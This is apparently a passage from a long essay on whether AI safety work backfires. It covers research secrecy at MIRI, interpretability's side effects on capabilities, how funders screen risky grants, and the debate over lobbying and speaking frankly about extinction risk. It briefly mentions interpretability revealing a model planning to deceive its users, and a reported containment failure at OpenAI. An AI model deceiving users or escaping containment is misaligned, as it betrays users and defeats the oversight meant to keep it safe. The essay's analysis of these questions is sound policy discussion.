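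MIRI didn't mention the nondisclosure policy in its published explanation of this turn, so the turn shouldn't be read as an admission that secrecy had failed. MIRI can also consistently tell everyone how dangerous it thinks AI is while keeping quiet about technical ideas that might help somebody build it.

### What the missing results leave open

Nobody outside MIRI can check whether the policy prevented any harm, because they would need to see the withheld results. Byrnes said in 2023 that he couldn't tell who was right about MIRI's secrecy, since he didn't know what was being kept secret. He wasn't sure that it was alignment research.

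The programme failed, and if MIRI's own staff could not build on the results, other people would probably have done little with them, good or bad. But a failed attempt at alignment may still contain an idea useful for capabilities, and an outsider might have seen how to repair the theory. Publishing would at least have let others look for the mistake and avoid repeating it.

MIRI's published work is a poor guide to the research it kept private. The published work includes logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. In 2018 Soares observed that machine learning researchers weren't using it, so it had evidently done little for capabilities. But MIRI chose what to release, and by 2020 it was warning readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

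The drawbacks of secrecy are somewhat easier to see. Kwa's team missed criticism that would have changed its plans. Kwa and Bird Concept had both heard former MIRI employees complain about having to build a piece of software without knowing what it was for. The expected trouble with funding is less apparent. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy, without holding a formal fundraiser. A commenter on the 2023 essay blamed the lack of major publications for MIRI's declining influence in the field it had helped to start. Another replied that putting research ahead of communication had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about the research.

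None of this shows that secrecy caused the programme to fail. Ambitious theories usually fail, and MIRI's open research did not solve alignment either. The record contradicts Soares's prediction that the policy would bring quick progress, but it doesn't show whether the policy prevented a disaster or only hid unsuccessful mathematics.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a trained model to work out how it reaches its answers. They can read every number in the model but understand only some of what the numbers mean. Kwa, who was looking for interpretability projects after his time at MIRI, compared the field with neuroscience. Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would help them far more than a new theory. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of that scanner and lack only the software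 to interpret its readings.

Interpretability software could reveal that a model is planning to deceive its users. It might also show why a model makes mistakes, which parts of it waste computing power, or how to design a better one. Soares supports interpretability research but has asked people to keep it private when it could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggested that people consider safer topics, choose less risky questions within interpretability, or share their results only with selected people. In his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Byrnes pointed out that neither Soares nor Convergence Analysis was asking for all interpretability research to stop.

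The evidence of harm was thin when these arguments began. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a safety researcher who considered interpretability reliably beneficial could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it. Another researcher expected this to change, and cited a language model design published in December 2022. Its inventors had tested it on small artificial tasks, one of which came from interpretability research on how models continue a repeated pattern. This was a real but modest contribution to capabilities. Neither remark covers what interpretability has contributed since.

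A company that learns why its model makes a certain mistake can fix it and sell the model to more customers, even if the model gets no better at reasoning. People who fear that research will attract investment will therefore find more to worry about than people who fear that it will lead to scientific discoveries.

Interpretability can prevent a catastrophe only if people apply it to the most powerful models, which a few companies control. Sharing results only with "selected people" won't help with those models unless the group includes the companies' safety teams. But this would give the results to companies with strong incentives to use them for capabilities too. Privacy would still keep the methods from smaller rivals, which has some value if those rivals are more reckless.

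The case for privacy also depends on how much good ideas contribute to AI progress. One researcher in the 2022–23 discussion argued that the AI field persistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending more on larger models. On this view, safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by correcting that mistake, above all when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3, and they did so on purpose. If this is right, leaking an insight into how models work would matter much less than demonstrating that larger models are worth the money.

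### Choosing topics with few side effects

The AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a standard that would let people do safety research openly. They recommended working on problems with "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning that solving them makes AI safer but adds little or nothing to general abilities such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning.

Researchers can check this by measurement instead of trying to foresee every consequence. In image recognition, general ability is usually measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training a model to resist images altered to fool it tends to lower its ImageNet accuracy, so this work meets the standard. If such training became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would quickly take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

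Supporters of the standard acknowledged that safety research can speed up AI in another way, because companies are more likely to release systems that look safe. They considered this effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. They also warned that anyone who takes this concern too seriously will have to give up far more than research. Even discussing the risk of extinction draws attention to AI and might attract investment, but that is a bad reason to keep the risk secret.

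A critic thought the standard overlooked what businesses need. Companies hesitated to release models that confidently made false statements, so work on honesty could remove a major obstacle to selling them. Unreliability held back many other products too. Defenders of the standard replied that making AI more valuable is different from making it more capable. That is true, but higher sales can pay for a larger model next year.

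The same critic objected to judging projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another takes the same effort but produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has the better ratio. But if each unit of capabilities cancels X units of safety, the second is worth 10 − X units, which is more than the first whenever X is below 9. A strict rule against side effects would reject the second project even if X were 2.

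The critic also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up AI overall by less than 1 percent, or about two weeks over four years. This was a rough guess made without examining particular projects. Still, defenders of a strict rule have to argue either that the whole field's safety gains are worth less than two weeks of extra time, or that the speedup would be much larger.

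The critic did find one narrower restriction persuasive, that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study their dangers sooner. Building them advances capabilities directly, and much of the research would be just as easy later, once others had built such models. Under this restriction researchers would postpone some work, whereas a ban on side effects would keep them out of whole subjects for good.

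For the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and other researchers gave each model a single capability score based on its results on standard tests, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Models with higher capability scores generally did better on a popular test of truthfulness. They did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

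These correlations don't measure how much a given safety project helps capabilities. A method that makes a model more honest and changes nothing else doesn't help capabilities, even if more capable models usually score higher on honesty. A method that does well on a benchmark unrelated to capability may still make training cheaper. To estimate a project's effect on capabilities, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the new method, and then consider how others are likely to use the method.

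### Solving the problems that everyone can see

In 2025 an argument on LessWrong raised doubts even about safety work that adds nothing to capabilities. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and officials can recognise and understand them. A chatbot that gives instructions for making weapons has a legible problem. Other problems are so subtle or theoretical that few people with power notice them. The argument goes like this:

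1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or to allow its release, while it has a serious problem that they can see.
2. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward.
3. Leaders won't wait for a solution to problems they can't see.
4. So work on visible problems leaves less time to solve the hidden ones before release.

Suppose the visible problems of a powerful system will take three years to solve, and the hidden ones four. If the company releases the system once the visible problems are solved, people live with the hidden dangers for one year. Extra safety research that solves the visible problems a year sooner would double that period to two years. But if competition forces the company to release after two years regardless, the same research prevents a year of visible dangers. Whether the research helps therefore depends on whether the company would really wait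 for the visible problems to be solved.

Visible problems do sometimes make AI companies stop and fix them. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 over a visible containment failure and resumed after making repairs. But Microsoft released Sydney in 2023 with faults that became obvious within days. One commenter would not count on visible problems to prevent a release, because people with strong incentives are remarkably good at not noticing or understanding what is in front of them.

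Another commenter distrusted arguments for avoiding an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it, since this kind of reasoning can justify leaving almost anything broken. A supporter of the argument replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable model does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The sceptic saw a difference, because capabilities researchers build the dangerous thing themselves. That difference is real but smaller for theoretical work on capabilities, which may be several steps away from any dangerous system.

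Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't give safety researchers a reason to stop working. It supports choosing hidden problems over visible ones, or explaining a hidden problem so clearly that company leaders and officials can no longer overlook it, which usually means publishing.

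## How funders screen out projects that might backfire

A funder who fears doing harm can stop hundreds of other people's projects, whereas a researcher with the same fear can drop only their own. Funders have reason to be careful, because the people who apply to them are usually the ones who rate an idea most highly. But funders turn down most applications because the money would do more good elsewhere, and an applicant often can't tell whether this was the reason or the funder feared harm. Fear of harm was the reason if the funder would have approved the project had the worst possible result been wasted money.

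### The application

Open Philanthropy published six main considerations for its AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record and the project's cost-effectiveness. Another was whether applicants know the potential risks of their work and can decide which to deal with first. This is sensible, though it may favour people who already know how the AI safety community talks about risk. An experienced lobbyist might handle political dangers well but never think to write about them.

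Caution probably has more influence before anyone applies, when founders have to guess what a funder will tolerate. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that most explanations he had heard for why his organisation refused a project were wrong. Often Open Philanthropy liked the project but thought another funder suited it better. A founder who wrongly believes that funders fear controversy may abandon a project that no funder would have refused.

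The executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025, wanted funders to publish scoring systems. He had spent five years running grant rounds for homelessness services, where independent judges scored each application against written criteria. For example, a shelter programme could earn up to eight points by providing as many apartments as it had promised. He said he had built up CAIP without knowing what its donors expected, and might have turned the job down if he had known.

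One grantmaker objected that a group scored on its meetings with congressional staff would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. The director answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if they explained why. His comparison to apartments, which anyone can count, works less well for harm, because nobody can count the bills that a clumsy meeting helped to kill. Still, funders with written criteria would have to name the harm they expected, and applicants could respond.

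### The check for downside risk

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers mostly work part-time, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may score it too, and the fund approves the grant if the average score is high enough. The threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

This gives a worried manager a lot of power without a formal veto. If two managers score a project at +5 and a third scores it at −2, the average is about 2.7, which would have passed under the old threshold but fails under the new one. So whether one manager's worry blocks a project can depend on how selective the fund is that year.

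A prospective donor wanted assurance that giving to the LTFF would do more good than harm. One of the fund's managers replied that nobody could honestly provide it, and doubted that any work aimed at the long-term future could have more than a 60 or 70 percent chance of turning out well. This is a little more hopeful than Karnofsky's estimate. The manager warned against relying on the exact figures, and could imagine thinking for ten more years and then defending almost any number from just above 50 percent to about 90.

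The uncertainty comes from the number of steps between a grant and its intended result. Suppose a grant pays someone to persuade a senator to support a limit on the size of AI models. The senator has to be persuadable, the bill has to pass, and the limit has to make the world safer, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. Another participant in the discussion listed ways a grant for alignment research might backfire, such as by preventing a small accident that would otherwise have frightened governments into acting. A funder who refused every project that might backfire in some such way would have nothing left to fund. That participant still favoured funding promising alignment research.

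The LTFF manager responded by thinking of grants as many slightly favourable bets, but admitted that they might not average out. If a fund makes 100 independent grants of equal importance, each with a 55 percent chance of doing good and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm, it has about an 82 percent chance of doing good overall. If one of those grants matters twenty times as much as each of the others, the chance falls to about 62 percent. A funder should therefore spend most of its checking on the few grants that could outweigh the rest, and on beliefs that many of its grants depend on, since those grants could fail together.

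The manager said the LTFF took seriously the risk that its grants would advance AI capabilities, and guessed that it handled this risk better than most funders with similar aims. But it hadn't kept good records of the harm its grants had done, and the manager could not have listed its ten worst grants. Without such records, a fund can't learn whether its screening is too strict or too lax. The manager also thought that anyone who wanted to be much surer of doing no harm would have to give up more than 99.9 percent of their expected impact, and would still find it difficult.

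Funders screen advocacy more strictly than research. A failed research grant usually wastes money, whereas a failed campaign can turn a political party against a cause or help to pass a bad law. Congress seldom repeals a whole law, so a bad one could last for decades. One participant in a forum debate about slowing AI argued that funders should decide how much risk to accept based on what a grantee can do. The participant thought that specific, enforceable proposals worked out by experts could do a lot of good, while loud campaigns by people who knew little about policy might provoke opposition that spoiled later, better efforts.

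Someone asked in reply how much later those better efforts would come. Suppose a crude campaign has a 2 percent chance of winning a good law, and a careful effort in a few years has a 20 percent chance. If the campaign's backlash would cut that 20 percent to 17, the campaign does more harm than good. But if there is an even chance that the careful effort will come too late to matter, the backlash removes only 1.5 points on average, and the campaign is worth funding. Funders with short timelines should tolerate more political risk than funders with long ones, unless they think a backlash would come quickly too.

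### Asking other funders and experts

Before deciding, a funder can ask whether others have already refused the project. Drawing on work for the Long-Term Future Fund, Linch (2023) warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that there is sometimes a good reason why a fairly well-known project has no funding. Adverse selection here means that a new funder tends to receive the projects that better-informed funders have turned down. If the older funders can't publish what they know about an applicant, the new one may make a mistake they avoided.

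A commenter from Manifund, a funding platform, was persuaded to consult the LTFF and others somewhat more often, but doubted that the problem deserved much effort. The commenter compared funding work on the long-term future to investing in very young companies, where missing one huge success is worse than backing 99 failures. The analogy doesn't hold for projects that might backfire, because an investor can lose only the investment, while a harmful project can do damage far beyond the size of the grant.

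A new funder should give earlier refusals more weight if the earlier funders judged independently. Suppose half of all projects are good and each funder judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If three funders have independently rejected a project and a fourth likes it, the chance that it is good is about 6 percent. If the second and third copied the first, the chance is 50 percent.

People deciding whether to fund a project sometimes rely on other people's judgments of it. When CAIP applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, one of the people recommending grants admitted to relying mainly on what contacts in Washington said. One commenter on the forum found CAIP's case for itself strong but still hesitated, because the large funders could see the same case and weren't paying. If those funders had relied on the same few contacts,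 their decisions would have reflected a single judgment rather than several independent ones.

A refusal also shows little about a project's quality if the funder refused for an unrelated reason. The LTFF manager liked a few projects that the fund couldn't support for legal or public-relations reasons, and the fund tried to introduce the most promising ones to other donors. If it had sent only a form letter, other funders might have taken the unexplained refusal as a warning.

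People also guessed at why funders refused AI Safety Camp, a cheap online programme for people new to the field, when it ran short of money. One commenter saw a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to refuse it in its current form. A former participant who had donated €5,000 thought the refusals made no sense and were weak evidence against the camp. Critics mostly questioned the quality of its projects, and another former participant found it hard to see how the camp could do net harm. The dispute therefore seems to be more about how useful the camp was than whether it was dangerous.

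### What a funder is willing to stand behind

A donor may not want to be responsible for a project even if it passes every check on its merits. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a few subjects that had made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and said it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It also declined to start funding research on whether AI systems could have morally significant experiences.

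In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz objected to having his motive described as concern for public relations. He said that grants also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He felt responsible for what he paid for, and did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He said he supported other donors funding the work he was leaving.

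Moskovitz once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose the grants, but his staff persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz.

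These motives differ from fear that a project will do harm. A donor who says that others should fund a project evidently doesn't think it will make the world worse. But applicants get no money either way, and they may not learn why they were turned down.

The restriction can also exclude more than the donor intended. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast episode, Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claimed that it was no longer enough for a project's reputational risk to be low. It also had to be obviously low, he said, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. If Habryka is right, the restriction would have excluded safe projects that needed even a short explanation.

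A critic claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Muehlhauser replied that the restriction was much narrower. He confirmed that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said the boundaries were unclear and Good Ventures funded plenty of work with Republicans. He considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and regularly recommended it to other donors. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching his team had found few projects good enough.

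The critic replied that the other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, and that its largest donor's reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. Both accounts can be true, since good conservative applicants may be scarce partly because founders had heard they would struggle to get funding.

Good Ventures probably refused these groups because a politically active donor did not want to pay for the other side's organisations, which is his right. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it thought the groups would increase the danger from AI. The refusals could still cause a harm that cautious funders say they want to avoid. If nearly all the groups warning about AI have links to the left, Republicans have a reason to treat the warning as partisan. In October 2025 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would consider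 a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. It had also become willing to fund research on the moral status of AI systems.

### One funder or many

These reservations matter more when an applicant has few other funders to turn to. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed this, particularly for AI policy, and said that his side of the organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year. Even so, an organisation that needs millions of dollars a year has few alternatives if the largest funder refuses, so one refusal can come close to a veto.

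Suppose each funder would reject 20 percent of good projects and support 20 percent of harmful ones. If four funders decided independently, and any of them could pay for a whole project, almost every good project would be funded, but so would 59 percent of the harmful ones. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to funders as well as researchers.

More funders would bring other benefits that the calculation leaves out. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* mentions access to different networks and competition to decide faster, and adds that applicants may be afraid to criticise their only source of money. Funders can keep these benefits and limit the danger if they decide separately but warn each other about specific harms. For instance, it helps every funder to know that an applicant has mistreated staff, but hearing only that another fund rejected the applicant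 encourages funders to copy that decision.

Most people involved say they want more large donors. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to similar causes, seemed to be a second major source of money until it collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz regretted how much then depended on him. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had made this worse by declining to support projects of his meant to bring in other donors. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn, who was already working with Habryka, to fund those projects instead.

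### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP began work in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass laws strong enough to reduce the risk of catastrophe. It drafted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers, and more modest bills on cybersecurity and whistleblower protection. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and ran eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. They also organised a day of demonstrations at which researchers showed policymakers what AI could do.

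It is hard to say what this achieved. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, and CAIP's staff believed the edits had strengthened the bills. One edit protected the financial independence of safety officials. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in press releases. A former employee who wrote a sympathetic account admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the organisation had made. Much of its work went into relationships that were meant to produce results later.

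The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once, but the other large funders did not, and by June 2025 it could no longer pay any staff. It kept its website and legal existence but stopped work. The reasons that funders gave it were brief:

| Funder | Reason given | Sign of fear of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Too little added impact for its "especially high bar" for lobbying groups; doubts about political skill | Possibly, in the height of the bar |
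| Longview Philanthropy | More promising policy projects than its donors could fund | None |
| LTFF | None in its form letter; one manager later worried that CAIP was blurring its message | Some |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (some recommenders) | Better policy organisations had applied | None |
| Macroscopic Ventures | None | Unknown |

Taken at face value, these were mainly judgments that the work had low value. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas and thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not good enough. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work. The LTFF manager in the table feared that CAIP was conflating unreliable software with human extinction and might sacrifice honesty for influence. CAIP's director pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had discussed extinction risk openly. Another LTFF manager, who had once worked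 at CAIP, simply found political advocacy unpromising.

The director concluded, more harshly, that funders demanded too much of advocacy because they didn't understand it. He went through the public profiles of staff at the five main funders and found only one person who clearly had years of experience in political advocacy, plus five borderline cases. By his count, academic-style researchers outnumbered advocates among these grantmakers by almost four to one, slightly more than the ratio he estimated for people working on AI governance in the United States. He thought that these researchers would naturally favour research, and that the outside experts the grantmakers consulted were often too junior.

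He was an interested party, and he classified the profiles himself. But the lack of expertise is plausible, and it would help explain the high bar. A funder who can't tell a careful lobbyist from a careless one has to treat both as dangerous. The funder can then reject a good organisation out of fear of harm without saying so in the refusal letter, because that fear was built into the standard before anyone read the application.

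Tax law also made funding harder to get. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), the American type of nonprofit that may lobby without tight limits, and many foundations can't give to one at all. The former employee estimated that this ruled out about 38 percent of American giving. In its refusal, Open Philanthropy mentioned both the tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities", but didn't explain the second.

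CAIP had problems of its own. According to the former employee, it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early, including co-founder Thomas Larsen in the spring of 2024. The director said Larsen had found political change harder to achieve than expected in the time he thought was left, and preferred research and writing. The director suspected funders read too much into his departure.

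People who knew the funding world told the former employee that CAIP had trouble raising money mostly because of its own shortcomings, and this partly changed the employee's mind. None of them argued that CAIP had done net harm. Their explanation fits the fact that some funders gave money to other advocacy groups. It also counts against a simpler suspicion, raised by some commenters, that leading donors with ties to AI companies were reluctant to fund pressure on those companies. The commenter who began that discussion suspected unconscious sympathy and didn't accuse anyone of greed.

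One major donor told CAIP that it judged advocates by how much good their proposed laws would do and how likely the laws were to pass. The director couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do more good if they did. On that measure, a bill with a 1 percent chance of passing is as valuable as one with a 20 percent chance if it would do twenty times as much good. But nobody can measure the difference between a 1 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance, so a funder's estimate will depend largely on its general view of ambitious laws. Funders could wrongly refuse CAIP on these grounds even if they didn't fear it would do any harm.

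The case is therefore only limited evidence that fear of harm keeps useful advocacy from being funded. The fear seems to have raised the standard CAIP had to meet, but weak performance, competition and tax rules appear to have done at least as much to stop CAIP from meeting it.

### Recent changes among funders

Two of the funders had begun to add policy expertise before the director published his criticism of their staffing. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after it refused to fund CAIP for the final time, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist by June. The director welcomed both steps but thought one or two people couldn't assess a whole field.

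Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving later that year and relied less on a single donor's preferences. Berger wrote in October that the organization was working more with other donors, so it expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. That should weaken the near-veto, provided the other donors make their own judgments.

Some of the money also goes to political groups. Good Ventures made a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on present and future risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with its own large endowment, began to support the advocacy group Encode. The former CAIP employee guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of all spending on AI safety. The figure is rough because many political grants are private.

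The employee urged individuals to fill the gap, since they don't face the same legal limits as foundations. But small donors can't easily tell whether a lobbying group is likely to polarise Congress, so the employee proposed an informal network that would share recommendations only for advocacy that looked both promising and low-risk.

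## Staying out of policy and softening what is said there

Some funders worry that a clumsy lobbyist could turn Congress against AI safety. The same argument once kept much of the community out of politics. Until about 2022, people who feared extinction from AI generally tried not to speed the technology up, but few asked governments or the public to slow it down. More of them work on policy now, and much of the dispute is about how frankly they should speak. Nate Soares complains in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that many still hide what they believe.

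### Why people kept out

The blogger Scott Alexander gave several of the reasons in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). Readers often asked him why people who thought AI might end the world were so friendly with the people building it. It was as if oil companies and environmental activists saw themselves as one community and went to the same parties.

He thought that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, a company that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would overtake them. If American regulation slowed all of them, China might take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to come from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made the dates up, and he noted that a gap of thirty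 years might change the answer.

The length of the delay matters because safety researchers could use the time. Suppose a careful company has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with its first superintelligence, and a careless company would have a 30 percent chance if it built one on the same day. Letting the careless company win four years later is better only if research during those years cuts the careless company's risk by more than a third, to below 20 percent.

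Alexander also called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". He thought the safety community had a lot to lose by falling out with them, because they paid for safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, but if safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see the advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

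Other fears were political. If one party took up the cause, the other might oppose it for that reason alone. Governments that heard how powerful AI could become might decide to race to build it. People who warned of the danger years before anyone else could see it might have no credibility left when it came.

Alexander didn't reject regulation altogether. He imagined a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who distrust technology and people worried about biased algorithms, as well as rules that the largest companies would welcome for keeping out smaller rivals. He saw China as the biggest obstacle. When he told policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded very hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

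### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused the AI safety community of a double standard. Its members had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, even though they knew this was wildly ambitious. Yet many of them dismissed persuading companies and countries to slow down as too ambitious to think about.

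She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI. Her first guess was "probably", and she mainly wanted people to consider the idea properly before rejecting it. Alexander later wrote that he wasn't sure she disagreed with him.

Grace suspected that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people picture either sabotage or an impossibly complete world treaty. She used it for a broader range of actions. For example, researchers could agree in advance on when they would pause, funders could move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones, and governments could limit the supply of computing power. Many people also seemed to assume that a delay was useless unless it lasted forever, and that a rule was useless unless it stopped every dangerous project. She considered this a bad mental habit, since most real effects are neither zero nor infinite.

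Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, to show that such restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of babies, even though, as far as she knew, countries had not explicitly agreed to avoid it. When someone in China did it, he went to prison.

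These examples show that economic pressure does not make every useful technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Grace described some of this caution as probably excessive, and many people may die if a ban delays a vaccine for thirty years. AI also differs from most of her examples because its developers can point to a rival who seems close behind.

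She thought some people also avoided the subject because they hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, disliked appearing to oppose technology, or felt uncomfortable obstructing someone else's project. If she is right, fear of doing harm only partly explains why the community stayed out of politics, and some members may have used that fear to justify a choice they found convenient.

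### Which fears came true

Later events have counted against the worry about credibility. Grace had heard the objection that nobody could convince even AI professors that the technology was dangerous, let alone the public. Five months after her essay, many leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

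Officials took longer to be persuaded. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* who helped write a report, mostly in 2023, recalled strong resistance to using the word "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can). By 2025 the commenter knew of entire government offices that took the subject seriously. The early warnings evidently didn't use up the community's credibility in those years, though they still could if AI progress stalled for a decade.

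Alexander's fear for the most careful companies has partly come true. In July 2026 staff at AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". So a company that already took the warnings seriously bound itself first, but a major rival quickly promised to match it. The companies have accepted inspection and short pauses, not a lasting slowdown, so nobody has yet seen what happens when one of them gives up a large lead.

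Laws avoid much of this problem because they apply to careless companies too. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Relations with the industry have worsened in some places and improved in others. Companies and venture capitalists lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. But companies still employ safety teams, and Anthropic has given METR more access to its work than before.

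Personal hostility may damage these relations more than lobbying does. Under Soares's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who believe AI companies are risking extinction should call the staff evil and shun them. Another participant then compared the careerism of people at these companies to that of a Nazi official. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, found such comparisons abhorrent and said they did not make him want to talk to the people who made them. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic estimated a 25 percent or so chance that this work was a horrible mistake. A person with that much doubt might still change their mind, but calling them evil could well end the conversation.

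The issue has become somewhat partisan, but less than people feared. The Republican senator Ted Cruz championed a freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it, are both Democrats. The White House has been more consistently hostile to binding rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Axios reported in September 2026 that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. Later that month he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Safety campaigns may have hardened his position, though he also had the industry's money and the rivalry with China to consider.

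Governments now talk about AI as a race. Cruz has said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vice President J.D. Vance, asked whether the government could pause AI, wondered whether China would pause too. No one can tell how much the warnings contributed to this. Alexander noted in 2022, before extinction became a public issue, that China already treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security. ChatGPT and the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave governments much more concrete reasons to compete than any safety campaign did.

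### Talking about lesser dangers

Soares thinks that many people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone talk to officials about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect a better reception. His favourite counterexample is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he feared AI would improve itself until it wiped out humanity, and that he thought this could begin within three years.

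Soares gives a fuller argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky. He writes that people are good at noticing when someone argues for a concern that isn't their real one, because the details don't quite fit. He adds that rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to extinction.

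In the discussion of his post, Soares added that milder arguments can turn people who would have agreed about the largest danger into opponents. They can also make a later warning harder to believe. An official who was told last year that the problem was bioterrorism may be exasperated to hear this year that everyone is about to die.

Soares thinks softened messages are useless at best and have probably done harm so far. This reverses the older case for caution, which was that softening a message helps avoid a backlash. If he is right, a policy specialist can't avoid the risk of doing harm by choosing milder words.

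Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you believe is the central problem, which you can do politely. He even considers an executive courageous for saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is doing it because he expects to do it better than the next person. The advice is aimed at people who privately believe something more alarming than what they tell officials. Someone who considers bioterrorism the most urgent danger isn't being evasive when they say so.

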